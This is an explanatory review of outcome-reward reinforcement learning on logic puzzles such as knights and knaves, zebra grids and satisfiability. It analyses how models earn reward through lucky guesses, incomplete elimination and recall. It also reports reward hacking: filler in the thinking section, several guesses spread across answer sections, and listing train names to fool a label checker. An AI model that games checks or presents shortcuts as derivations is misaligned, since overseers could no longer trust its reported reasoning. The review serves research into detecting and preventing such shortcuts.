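# Right answers from wrong derivations in logic puzzles under outcome-reward reinforcement learning

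## Logic puzzles, answer-only rewards and what counts as a derivation

After learning to predict text, large language models are trained further in particular skills. One widely used method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer and sets a reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Logic puzzles suit RLVR because a program can check their answers exactly. Most of this training uses an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer, and sometimes on the layout of the response, but never on the reasoning. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a flawless deduction, so a model's score on puzzles doesn't show whether it deduces its answers. Finding out requires knowing what counts as deducing an answer.

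### The puzzle families

Knights and knaves are the inhabitants of an imaginary island. Knights tell only truths and knaves tell only lies. The logician Raymond Smullyan published a series of puzzles about them in 1978: each gives a few statements by islanders, and the solver must work out who is which. Chulin Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, state the puzzle formally. Let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be the statement that person makes. A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so each person satisfies "$B_i$ if and only if $S_i$", and a solution is an assignment of true or false to every $B_i$ that meets this condition for all $N$ people at once. In symbols, with the double arrow for "if and only if" and the large wedge for "and" across everyone on the island:

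$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} (B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i)$$

Their generator builds random statements from simple claims ("Aurora is a knave") and the connectives and, or, not, if-then, and if and only if. It then tries all $2^N$ ways of assigning knight or knave to the $N$ people and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one is consistent with the statements. About 30% of random eight-person puzzles pass.

That formula is a special case of Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, start from satisfiability formulas directly and have a language model retell each one as a story with conditions. They set the difficulty by changing the number of clauses, the separate conditions that must all hold.

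Zebra puzzles, also known as grid puzzles, describe a row of houses. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) defines them as having $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has $N$ values, and each value belongs to exactly one house. The paper's worked example has three houses and six clues: Arnold does not live in house 1; Eric drinks milk; the photographer does not live in house 1; the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker; Arnold drinks water; and the milk drinker does not live in house 2.

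This puzzle can be solved by forward deduction alone. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so cannot live in house 1, and the last clue excludes house 2. Eric therefore drinks milk in house 3, and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold cannot live in house 1, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water, which leaves Peter in house 1 with tea. Eric must then be the photographer and Peter the gardener. Before any clue is applied, a grid with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes allows $(N!)^M$ arrangements. That is 216 for this puzzle and more than $10^{17}$ for six houses with six attributes. Many of the larger puzzles require the solver to make an assumption, follow it to a contradiction and then retract it.

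In Sudoku, the most familiar family of logic puzzles, the goal is to fill a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A small version uses a 4×4 grid and the digits 1 to 4. The generator in *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) starts from a full grid and removes digits as long as a solver confirms that only one completion remains. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once.

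All these puzzles are attractive for training because nobody has to write or mark them. *RLVE* (2025) describes the setup as a question template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that verifies answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 100 such generators with their verifiers. Researchers can make the puzzles harder by adding islanders, houses or clauses. The puzzles also need no outside knowledge, so a failure is hard to attribute to a missing fact.

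Stojanovski and colleagues also claim that generating puzzles removes the worry about memorised answers, because no two generated puzzles are identical. This is plausible for large puzzles, because Chulin Xie et al. put the number of distinct eight-person puzzles at around $10^{24}$. But Xie et al. could assemble only 200 two-person training puzzles because there were too few distinct combinations. A study can also fix its training set in advance, as *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) does with 20,000 puzzles per task, and a long enough run will then repeat puzzles.

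### Zoey and Oliver

In *Logic-RL*, Tian Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on knights and knaves puzzles. Their example puzzle has two islanders, Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

Oliver's statement links two claims, "Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave", and is true when both are true or both are false. If Oliver is a knight, the statement is true, and since its first claim is true, its second must be too, so Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knave, the statement is false, so exactly one of the claims is true. The first is false, so the second is true, and Zoey is again a knave. Since Zoey is a knave in both cases, Zoey's remark is false, and Oliver is a knight. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) found that the stronger models of 2024 mostly went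 wrong at steps like this last one, where they had to draw the right consequence from a false statement.

If a model wrote this reasoning out before its answer, the text would be its trace. "Zoey is a knave" is a valid step in the trace because the puzzle's clues and rules entail it, meaning that no assignment that satisfies them all makes Zoey a knight. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to test statements for this property. "Suppose Oliver is a knave" is not an error even though Oliver is a knight, since a supposition asserts nothing. But the conditional that follows from it, "if Oliver is a knave, then Zoey is a knave", has to hold.

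A derivation is a sequence of steps, each following from the clues and earlier steps, that ends in the answer and rules out the alternatives. The trace "Zoey is a knave. Oliver is a knight." is not a derivation, even though the clues entail both statements, because it gives no argument for them. With two islanders, there are four possible assignments of knight and knave. A derivation can show that Oliver's statement excludes the two in which Zoey is a knight and that Zoey's remark excludes the one in which both are knaves, leaving only the answer.

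The solution above tries cases, which is a legitimate way to deduce something. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method in a prompt and calls it "supposition following": assume a type for one character, trace the consequences, and conclude once every proposition has been checked without contradiction. Chulin Xie et al. automated a similar method to produce model solutions. Their program takes the islanders one at a time, assumes a type for each, checks it against the statements so far and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. In one puzzle, it takes 13 steps to establish that all five islanders are knaves.

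That puzzle has a shorter route to its solution. The islander Isabella claims that Alexander is a knight if and only if Alexander is a knave, which is false whatever Alexander is. Isabella is therefore a knave, and the identities of the other four follow one by one without any suppositions. Both routes are derivations, so a checker cannot simply compare a trace with a reference text.

Trying cases counts as a derivation only if every case is closed. Even the program can fail this condition, because it stops at the first assignment that survives. Suppose it starts with Zoey and tries knight before knave. Zoey as a knight fails with either type for Oliver. Zoey as a knave fits with Oliver as a knight, so the program stops without checking the case in which both are knaves. One more line would close that case, since Zoey's remark would then be true and knaves do not say true things. A reader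 who trusts the puzzle's maker to have allowed only one solution can skip that line. But the puzzle's text does not state that there is only one solution, so an answer reached this way rests partly on that assumption as well as on the clues.

### One round of training

RLVR takes no account of these distinctions. The company DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes a typical round in *DeepSeek-R1*, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

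1. The model writes a group of responses to one question, each with a trace and a final answer. DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response, checks it and assigns a reward.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
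4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment covers the whole response, trace included.

Suppose a model answers the Zoey and Oliver puzzle 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one of the four right responses contains the full derivation and the other three contain nonsense followed by a lucky guess, all four still get +1.73. If all 16 responses had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the round would not have changed the model's reasoning, even if it was bad.

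Step 2 does not use the trace. For knights and knaves, *Sequential Beats Joint* compares the model's list of names and roles with the stored solution and gives 1 only for an exact match. The verifier in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) needs no stored solution, because it parses the islanders' statements again and tests the proposed assignment against each. Both programs establish that the assignment is correct, but not how the model reached it. In some tasks, checking the answer does check the working. One is the arithmetic game Countdown, also used in the 2026 paper, where the model must reach a target number from a few given ones and its answer is the sequence of operations.

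DeepSeek-AI deliberately rewarded correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Its reward also included a component for layout, as did that of Tian Xie et al., who used REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO.

Rewarding only the final answer can still improve the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that the groups are large and that correct traces lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. The second assumption seems safe for logic puzzles, since a complete derivation always gives the right answer if the model copies it out faithfully. But the strength of the effect depends on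 the gap between the two success rates, and the pressure towards deduction almost disappears where a shortcut succeeds almost as often. Even when the theorem holds, an individual lucky guess still receives its full advantage.

### Four ways to be right without the derivation

Guessing is the simplest way to reach a right answer without a valid derivation. The model states an assignment without justifying it in the trace, and on a puzzle with four possible assignments, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

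In incomplete elimination, the model makes valid deductions but stops before ruling out every alternative. It might prove that Zoey is a knave and then pick Oliver's type at random, which is right half the time. Or it might stop at the first assignment that fits, as the program above does. If the puzzle has only one solution, that assignment is always correct, so an outcome reward can never distinguish this shortcut from a complete derivation.

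To recall an answer, a model only needs to have seen the puzzle before. Chulin Xie et al. used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, until their models solved nearly all of the easier training puzzles. Changing a single statement made the models fail many of the puzzles they had solved. A trace that accompanies a recalled answer may look like an argument, but the answer would have been the same without it.

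The remaining possibility is that the network works out the answer correctly but the trace does not show how. Chulin Xie et al. have good evidence that networks can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 10,000 eight-person puzzles paired with answers but no reasoning. It then solved 52% of the eight-person test puzzles, up from almost none before the training. A random guess is right once in 256 tries, and the test puzzles were not in the training set, so neither guessing nor recall of whole puzzles can explain the result.

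The same team also studied Meta's Llama3-8B after similar training. They fitted a simple classifier to the network's intermediate outputs to separate true from false statements about a puzzle, and it did so almost perfectly around the 14th and 15th layers. They tested the classifier on the same statements they had fitted it to, which inflates its accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for the same model before fine-tuning, and this comparison is more informative than the near-perfect score.

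Those models learned by imitation. For models trained with RLVR, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports many tasks on which the answer was almost fully determined before the trace began. Unlike guessing or recall, this kind of hidden computation can carry over to new puzzles as well as a written derivation would, but a reader cannot check it.

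One model can do several of these at once. As Chulin Xie et al. continued fine-tuning, the models memorised a larger share of the training puzzles and also became more accurate on puzzles outside the training set.

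## Working out how much reward guessing and elimination can earn

The starting point for working out how much reward guessing can earn is the guess rate, the probability that an answer picked at random from the allowed answers is correct. A puzzle with $m$ allowed answers, one of them correct, has a guess rate of $1/m$, which can be calculated before training from the form of the answer.

### Guess rates by puzzle type

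In SATBench, the model must decide whether all the conditions in a story can hold at once, so the guess rate is 1/2. When the model must judge a conclusion true, false or unknown, the rate is 1/3. AR-LSAT, a benchmark of logic games from the American law-school admission test, has five options per question, for a rate of 1/5. When the answer is a full assignment, the rate falls quickly as the puzzle grows. It is $2^{-N}$ with $N$ knights and knaves, and $1/(N!)^M$ in a grid puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes.

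GRPO compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so the chance that at least one guess in a group succeeds also matters. If each guess succeeds with probability $g$, that chance is $1-(1-g)^8$ for a group of eight.

| Task | Allowed answers | Guess rate | At least one of eight guesses is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable or not | 2 | 1/2 | 99.6% |
| True, false or unknown | 3 | 1/3 | 96.1% |
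| Two islanders | 4 | 1/4 | 90.0% |
| AR-LSAT question | 5 | 1/5 | 83.2% |
| Five islanders | 32 | 1/32 | 22.4% |
| Grid, 3 houses and 3 attributes | 216 | 1/216 | 3.6% |
| Eight islanders | 256 | 1/256 | 3.1% |
| Grid, 6 houses and 6 attributes | about $1.4\times10^{17}$ | about $7\times10^{-18}$ | practically never |

A model can beat the guess rate without reasoning if some answers are more common than others. If 70% of the stories in a training set are satisfiable, always answering "satisfiable" earns the reward 70% of the time.

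Some published AR-LSAT scores are below the 20% that random picking would earn. Ali and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, with an ordinary natural-language prompt. It scored 13.0% before training with an outcome reward and 18.7% after. The larger Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 7.0% before training. Random picking would almost never do that badly on 230 questions, so many responses probably contained no readable answer. A score below 20% therefore doesn't rule out guessing, since the model may guess whenever it does answer.

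Scores above the guess rate can be roughly corrected for guessing. If a model derives a share $d$ of its answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its accuracy is $a = d + (1-d)g$, so $d = (a-g)/(1-g)$. Outcome-reward training with a prompt that mixed plain language and formal statements brought Qwen3-4B-Thinking to 66.5% on AR-LSAT. If $g$ is 1/5, the derived share is 58%. But if the model could usually narrow the options down to two before guessing, $g$ would be 1/2 and the derived share only 33%.

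Guessing is less likely to succeed on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The test set that Ali and colleagues used has puzzles with two to eight islanders, and if each size is equally common, a random guess at the whole assignment is right about 7% of the time. Such guessing can't explain the 73.6% that Qwen3-1.7B reached after outcome-reward training with the mixed prompt. They also report the share of individual islanders that a model identifies correctly. Random guessing averages 50% on that measure, and the same model scored 55.6% before training.

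### How elimination raises the odds

Suppose the five options of an AR-LSAT question are five possible schedules. A model can take a single clue, discard every schedule that breaks it, and guess among the rest. Discarding one option raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1/5 to 1/4, discarding two raises it to 1/3, and discarding three raises it to 1/2. If the model discards all four wrong options, it has deduced the answer, assuming that one of the options is correct.

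Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put guessing and elimination into one formula. When the reasoning is flawed, the probability of still picking the right one of $n$ options is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is how strongly the model favours the correct option for other reasons, such as the wrong options being easy to rule out. With five options and pure guessing, the formula gives 0.2. If half the weight moves to a preference that leads the model to the correct option 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.4.

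Their experiments suggest that $s$ can matter a great deal. They cut questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, down to two options, which fixed the guess rate in training at 1/2. They trained models on these questions with GRPO and tested them on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B reached 39.9% when the wrong option in training was the one it found easiest to dismiss, and 47.0% when it was the most tempting one. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 49.4% and 53.2%. These are knowledge questions, but on a logic puzzle too, a shortcut can earn much more than random guessing among the options would. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoided the problem by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open-ended ones.

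Puzzles without answer options allow a similar shortcut. In the three-house grid puzzle with Eric, Arnold and Peter, three of the six clues place Eric and the milk in house 3 and the cook in house 2, which cuts the 216 possible arrangements to 8. Each remaining clue halves that number, so a model that uses all but the last clue and guesses between the two arrangements left is right half the time.

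In a knights and knaves puzzle, a model can work out the islanders whose types follow quickly from their statements and guess the rest. On an eight-person puzzle, working out five islanders raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 1/256 to 1/8. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 3% to 66%.

When the solution is unique, stopping at the first assignment that fits is an even better shortcut, because it always earns the reward if the checks are correct. If the model tries assignments in random order without repeats, it needs an average of 2.5 checks with two islanders and 128.5 with eight, so on larger puzzles it may run out of space before it finds the solution.

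How well guessing and elimination work depends on what the designer guarantees about the puzzle. Before rewarding any steps, Ali and colleagues check that the constraints of a grid puzzle allow exactly one assignment. For AR-LSAT they require only that exactly one option be correct, because several assignments may satisfy the rules. When a question is about what *could* be true, one fitting assignment in which an option holds proves that option, but when it is about what *must* be true, one fitting assignment can only rule options out. In satisfiability tasks, a fitting assignment proves "satisfiable". Proving "unsatisfiable" requires excluding every assignment, but a model can give that answer after an incomplete search finds nothing.

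### One lucky answer in a group of eight

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle eight times, as in the GRPO training of Ali and colleagues, and one attempt earns a reward of 1 through a lucky guess while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}$, or about 0.331. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.125}{\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}}\approx +2.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.125}{\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}}\approx -0.38$$

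The successful attempt would get the same +2.65 if its derivation were flawless. An attempt with several valid deductions and a slip at the end gets −0.38, just like one full of nonsense.

If a share $p$ of the group is right, each right response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half the group is right and grows as right responses become rarer. So training reinforces a lucky guess most strongly on puzzles that the model can hardly ever solve.

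Penalising wrong answers doesn't change this by itself. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are identical because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Some methods, including *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025), skip the division. With rewards of 1 and 0, the only success in a group of eight then gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, but a correct guess still earns as much as a derivation.

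Zhan and colleagues also studied training that reuses earlier successes. Many successful maths traces in which the model had been very uncertain about its next words reached the right answer by luck, despite incorrect reasoning. Repeated training on these traces produced what they call a "snowball effect". In one case, models wrote invalid blocks of code in answer to maths problems, a habit that can be attributed to such traces.

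Their method favours problems of medium difficulty, which the model gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. This is sensible for maths problems with open-ended answers. But a model that guesses at random on "satisfiable or not" is right about half the time, so the same rule would also favour puzzles that the model cannot solve at all.

### Why guessing can still lose

Guessing also produces wrong answers, which GRPO discourages. If a model derives some answers and guesses others, and the derivations succeed more often, then guesses fall below the group's average reward more often than above it. Over many groups, training should make guessing less likely.

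This is the reasoning behind the theorem by Wen and colleagues. They count a trace as correct if it is both logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a correct trace leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for all other traces, and $p_c$ the share of traces that are correct. In a large group, the average reward is $\mu = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. Subtracting $\mu$ from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the average advantages:

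$$\text{correct traces: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{other traces: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Correct traces come out positive and the others negative whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ and the group contains both right and wrong answers. For example, suppose a quarter of a model's traces are complete derivations that always give the right answer, and the rest all use the same shortcut.

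| Shortcut | $\beta$ | Average advantage of a derivation | Average advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among 256 assignments | 0.004 | +1.72 | −0.57 |
| Guess among five options | 0.2 | +1.22 | −0.41 |
| Narrow to two options, then guess | 0.5 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Heuristic that is right nine times in ten | 0.9 | +0.28 | −0.09 |
| Stop at the first fit, with a unique solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

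With five options, a correct guess still gets an advantage of +1.22, the same as a derivation. But four guesses in five are wrong and get −0.82, so guessing averages −0.41. In the last row every response is right, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the shortcut.

Wen and colleagues support the theorem with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the trace. The older measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of $K$ responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K is the probability that at least one has both the right answer and a correct trace.

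The difference matters because more attempts make it more likely that at least one guess is right. One of their tests was the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would give a Pass@K of about 64% on it at $K = 1{,}024$. On a five-option question, random guessing would reach about 97% with only 16 attempts.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on maths problems. The untrained model caught up on Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every $K$ up to 1,024. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, though it comes from mathematics, and a language model judged the traces. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of maths problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

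### Where the argument weakens

The theorem treats a whole response as a single choice, but a model has to decide how to begin before it knows whether its derivation will succeed. Suppose a full solution to a five-option question takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any slip leaves it picking an option at random. If it attempts the derivation, it answers correctly about 49% of the time. If it instead rules out three wrong options with easy checks and guesses between the other two, it answers correctly 50% of the time. Guessing therefore earns slightly more reward on average, even though a derivation without slips always gives the right answer in this example.

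Guessing would earn much less reward if the puzzles had more possible answers. Having few possible answers also makes flawed derivations more likely to succeed by accident, so the reward is less useful for identifying which steps were wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ may not exceed $\beta$ when a bias from pre-training happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

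The theorem also assumes large groups, which usually contain both derivations and guesses. If a model derives its answer in 5% of attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no derivation. In those groups, GRPO only compares lucky guesses with unlucky ones. On a yes-or-no puzzle, nearly all of these groups still have mixed rewards, so they update the model in largely random directions.

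If derivations are rare enough, a model may never learn them in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tests how rarity affects learning, using small models trained from scratch on simple text games. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. When the models' original training data showed this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, the models learned it in 9 of 10 GRPO runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts. When the data showed it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, they learned it in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, GRPO kept rewarding the key, which reduced the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

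The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Runs with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch, and runs with about 80 had a 90% chance. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. The same counting method can be used for logic puzzles, but the threshold of 35 can't, because it changed with the learning rate, the training algorithm and the size of the model. For example, a model that completes a derivation once in 1,000 attempts, in groups of eight, needs about 4,400 groups before 35 of them can be expected to contain a completed derivation.

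### Lucky answers, faltered derivations and refusals

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, separate responses that the theorem lumps together. They work on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and they call reasoning faithful if the required evidence supports it. A *faithful* response has faithful reasoning and a right answer. A *lucky* one has a right answer despite unfaithful reasoning. A *faltered* one reasons faithfully but ends in a wrong answer, for instance because of a slip in the last line. The remaining responses are wrong in both respects. With an answer-only reward, they argue, training pushes the model roughly in the direction

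$$\nabla P(\text{faithful}) + \nabla P(\text{lucky}) - \nabla P(\text{faltered})$$

where $\nabla P$ is the direction of change that would make that kind of response more likely. They call the lucky term noise and the faltered term damage. With rewards of 1 and 0, the faltered term isn't really a separate force. The four probabilities add up to one, so making right answers more likely necessarily makes the faltered and wrong responses, taken together, less likely. But the complaint stands, because valid reasoning with a slip at the end gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess.

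Faltered responses can be common. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used all the evidence a question required, it gave the right answer only 73% of the time, as judged by another language model. A puzzle model that often miscopied its conclusions would also have a lower $\alpha$, which would weaken the incentive to derive anything.

This analysis is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that GRPO discourages flawed reasoning. Gui and colleagues look only at lucky responses, whose advantage is positive, while Wen and colleagues average the advantage over both lucky responses and those with wrong answers, and that average is negative. The outcome depends on whether training can distinguish lucky responses from unlucky ones. Training can't improve the odds of a coin flip, so blind guessing should lose to derivation where derivation works. But some ways of eliminating options succeed more often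 than others, and GRPO will favour the better ones. That raises $\beta$ and shrinks the gap on which the theorem depends.

There is some evidence that this happens in mathematics. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward and used another language model to look for flawed steps in its successful traces, including guessed answers and skipped reasoning. The share of successes with such flaws stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. If accuracy doubled from 40% to 80% with that share constant, and correct traces always gave right answers, the success rate of flawed traces would have risen from about 17% to 55%. In the training run that Wen and colleagues examined, the share of correct traces among right answers did grow, but slowly. Ding and colleagues also found that flawed successes speed up learning at first and hold it back later, so removing all of them from the start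 may slow early learning.

An answer-only reward also discourages a model from admitting that it is stuck. Gui and colleagues point out that a refusal always earns 0, while any attempt has some chance of earning 1. A model that has proved that Zoey is a knave but can't work out Oliver's type can expect more reward from guessing than from refusing. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a refusal earns more than a wrong answer does.

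### Signs of guessing in trained models

No one seems to have published a count of how often RLVR-trained models guess or stop eliminating possibilities early on deductive puzzles, though some studies have measured related things.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that after outcome-reward training on puzzles, the average number of hypotheses per trace on a set of very hard maths problems fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and the average number of backtracks fell from 0.41 to 0.08. In a logic puzzle, a solver rules out alternative cases by supposing and backtracking, so a similar fall there could mean that the model leaves more cases open. It could also mean that the model has become better at choosing where to start, which is close to the paper's own explanation.

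*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment, though on an inductive logic task. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. GPT-5-mini did this 84 times at its highest reasoning effort and never at its lowest. Models trained without RLVR never did it, but they differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways.

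Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled comparison. They trained two copies of one model with the same RLVR procedure and changed only the checker. Under the simple checker, the model increasingly produced rules that listed individual trains and worked only for those trains. Under a checker that renamed the trains before testing the rule, it did not. A model can therefore learn a shortcut that the outcome reward fails to exclude. However, listing trains exploits a checker that defines a right answer too loosely, whereas a lucky guess on a deductive puzzle can produce an answer that is actually right.

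The broadest audit of right answers with bad methods is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026), which examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for right answers reached by guessing, searching or checking a remembered candidate, without a valid derivation. These made up 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, the lowest share, and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's, the highest. The definition excludes eliminating explicit answer choices and exhaustive case analysis, but includes stopping at the first candidate that fits without showing that the search was complete. The panel of language models that audited the solutions missed 39% of the cases that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

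The audit compared finished models, so it can't show whether RLVR causes these shortcuts. The share of solutions with shortcuts mostly fell across successive versions of the same model, from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Ren and colleagues think this suggests that current post-training, the training that follows text prediction, reduces some kinds of shortcut but doesn't eliminate them.

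## Stopping models from exploiting the answer format

Besides guessing, a model can earn an outcome reward by exploiting the program that reads its response. That program has to find the final answer in free text, so designers tell the model to put its reasoning and its answer in marked sections, and often reward it for doing so. Some models then learn to produce these sections without putting the intended reasoning in them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *Logic-RL*, the February 2025 study that contains the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, gives the fullest account of it for logic puzzles.

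### The Logic-RL training run

Tian Xie et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves puzzles. The puzzles had three to seven islanders, and training mixed all sizes from the start. They chose REINFORCE++ because it was more stable and more accurate than GRPO in their tests. PPO reached high accuracy but trained much more slowly.

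The team prompted the model to write its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its conclusion between a pair of "answer" tags. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model starts in the reasoning section. Qwen2.5-Math-7B strongly tended to write Python code, which often broke the format even after the team penalised it.

The reward program checked the layout with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The early rules were too loose, and the team consistently saw reward hacking. They list seven kinds of hacking and give examples of the rules they added: each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking must include genuine reasoning, and the conclusion must be readable and easy to extract. The paper doesn't match rules to exploits, so the pairing below is a reconstruction.

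| Exploit | Relevant rule | Can text matching enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the thinking section | Each tag once, in order | Yes for missing tags, but not for an empty argument between them |
| Reasoning inside the answer tags | Extractable conclusion | Yes, if the pattern allows only names and types there |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Each tag once; genuine reasoning | Only when the guesses are in separate answer sections |
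| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Extractable conclusion; genuine reasoning | Yes in the answer section, but not in the thinking section |
| Giving a correct answer in a form the program can't extract | Extractable conclusion | Yes |
| Reopening the thinking after answering | Each tag once, in order | Yes |
| Repeating the question, or writing filler such as "thinking process here" | Genuine reasoning | Only for known phrases and close copies |

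If a program accepts a response when any of its answer sections is right, a model can improve its odds by putting a different guess in each section. With three guesses on a three-islander puzzle, its chance of success is 3 in 8 instead of 1 in 8. Allowing only one answer section removes this advantage. The model can still write several guesses in its thinking section and submit one of them, which doesn't improve its odds but does let it answer without deriving the solution.

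Filler is harder to stop. The prompt's example has the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags, so a model can fill the section with similar text. A designer can ban the phrase and reject any thinking section that repeats too much of the question, but the model can then write something that only looks like reasoning. In the Zoey and Oliver puzzle, "Oliver is a knight, so Zoey is a knave" is a valid inference from Oliver's statement. Changing "knave" to "knight" makes it invalid, and to detect that, a program has to work out what the clues entail.

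Requiring a minimum response length wouldn't solve the problem. Tian Xie et al. compared two training runs with different settings and puzzle difficulties. In one, responses became slightly shorter while accuracy rose, and in the other, responses kept getting longer with no gain in accuracy. Checking for words associated with careful reasoning wouldn't solve it either. Responses that contained "re-evaluate" had higher answer scores and those with "recheck" had lower ones, but rewarding "re-evaluate" would mainly teach the model to write it.

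### What a well-formatted guess earns

The repaired reward has two parts. A correct layout earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. A fully correct answer earns +2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2. A correct response in the right layout therefore earns 3, a wrong one in the right layout −0.5, and a response with a broken layout and no readable answer −3. If a guess in the right layout succeeds with probability $g$, its average reward is

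$$1 + 2g - 1.5(1-g) = 3.5g - 0.5$$

With two islanders, $g$ is 1/4 and purely random guessing earns 0.375 on average. That average falls to about −0.06 with three islanders, −0.47 with seven and −0.49 with eight. The training puzzles had three to seven islanders, so the average reward for purely random guessing was negative throughout training. But a model that works out every islander except one and then guesses the last one earns 1.25 on average, however large the puzzle.

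A negative average reward for guessing doesn't necessarily discourage it, because training compares responses with one another. Suppose that early in training, six responses in a group of eight have a broken layout and earn −3, while two contain wrong guesses in the right layout and earn −0.5. Under GRPO, the wrong guesses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training reinforces both the layout and the guessing.

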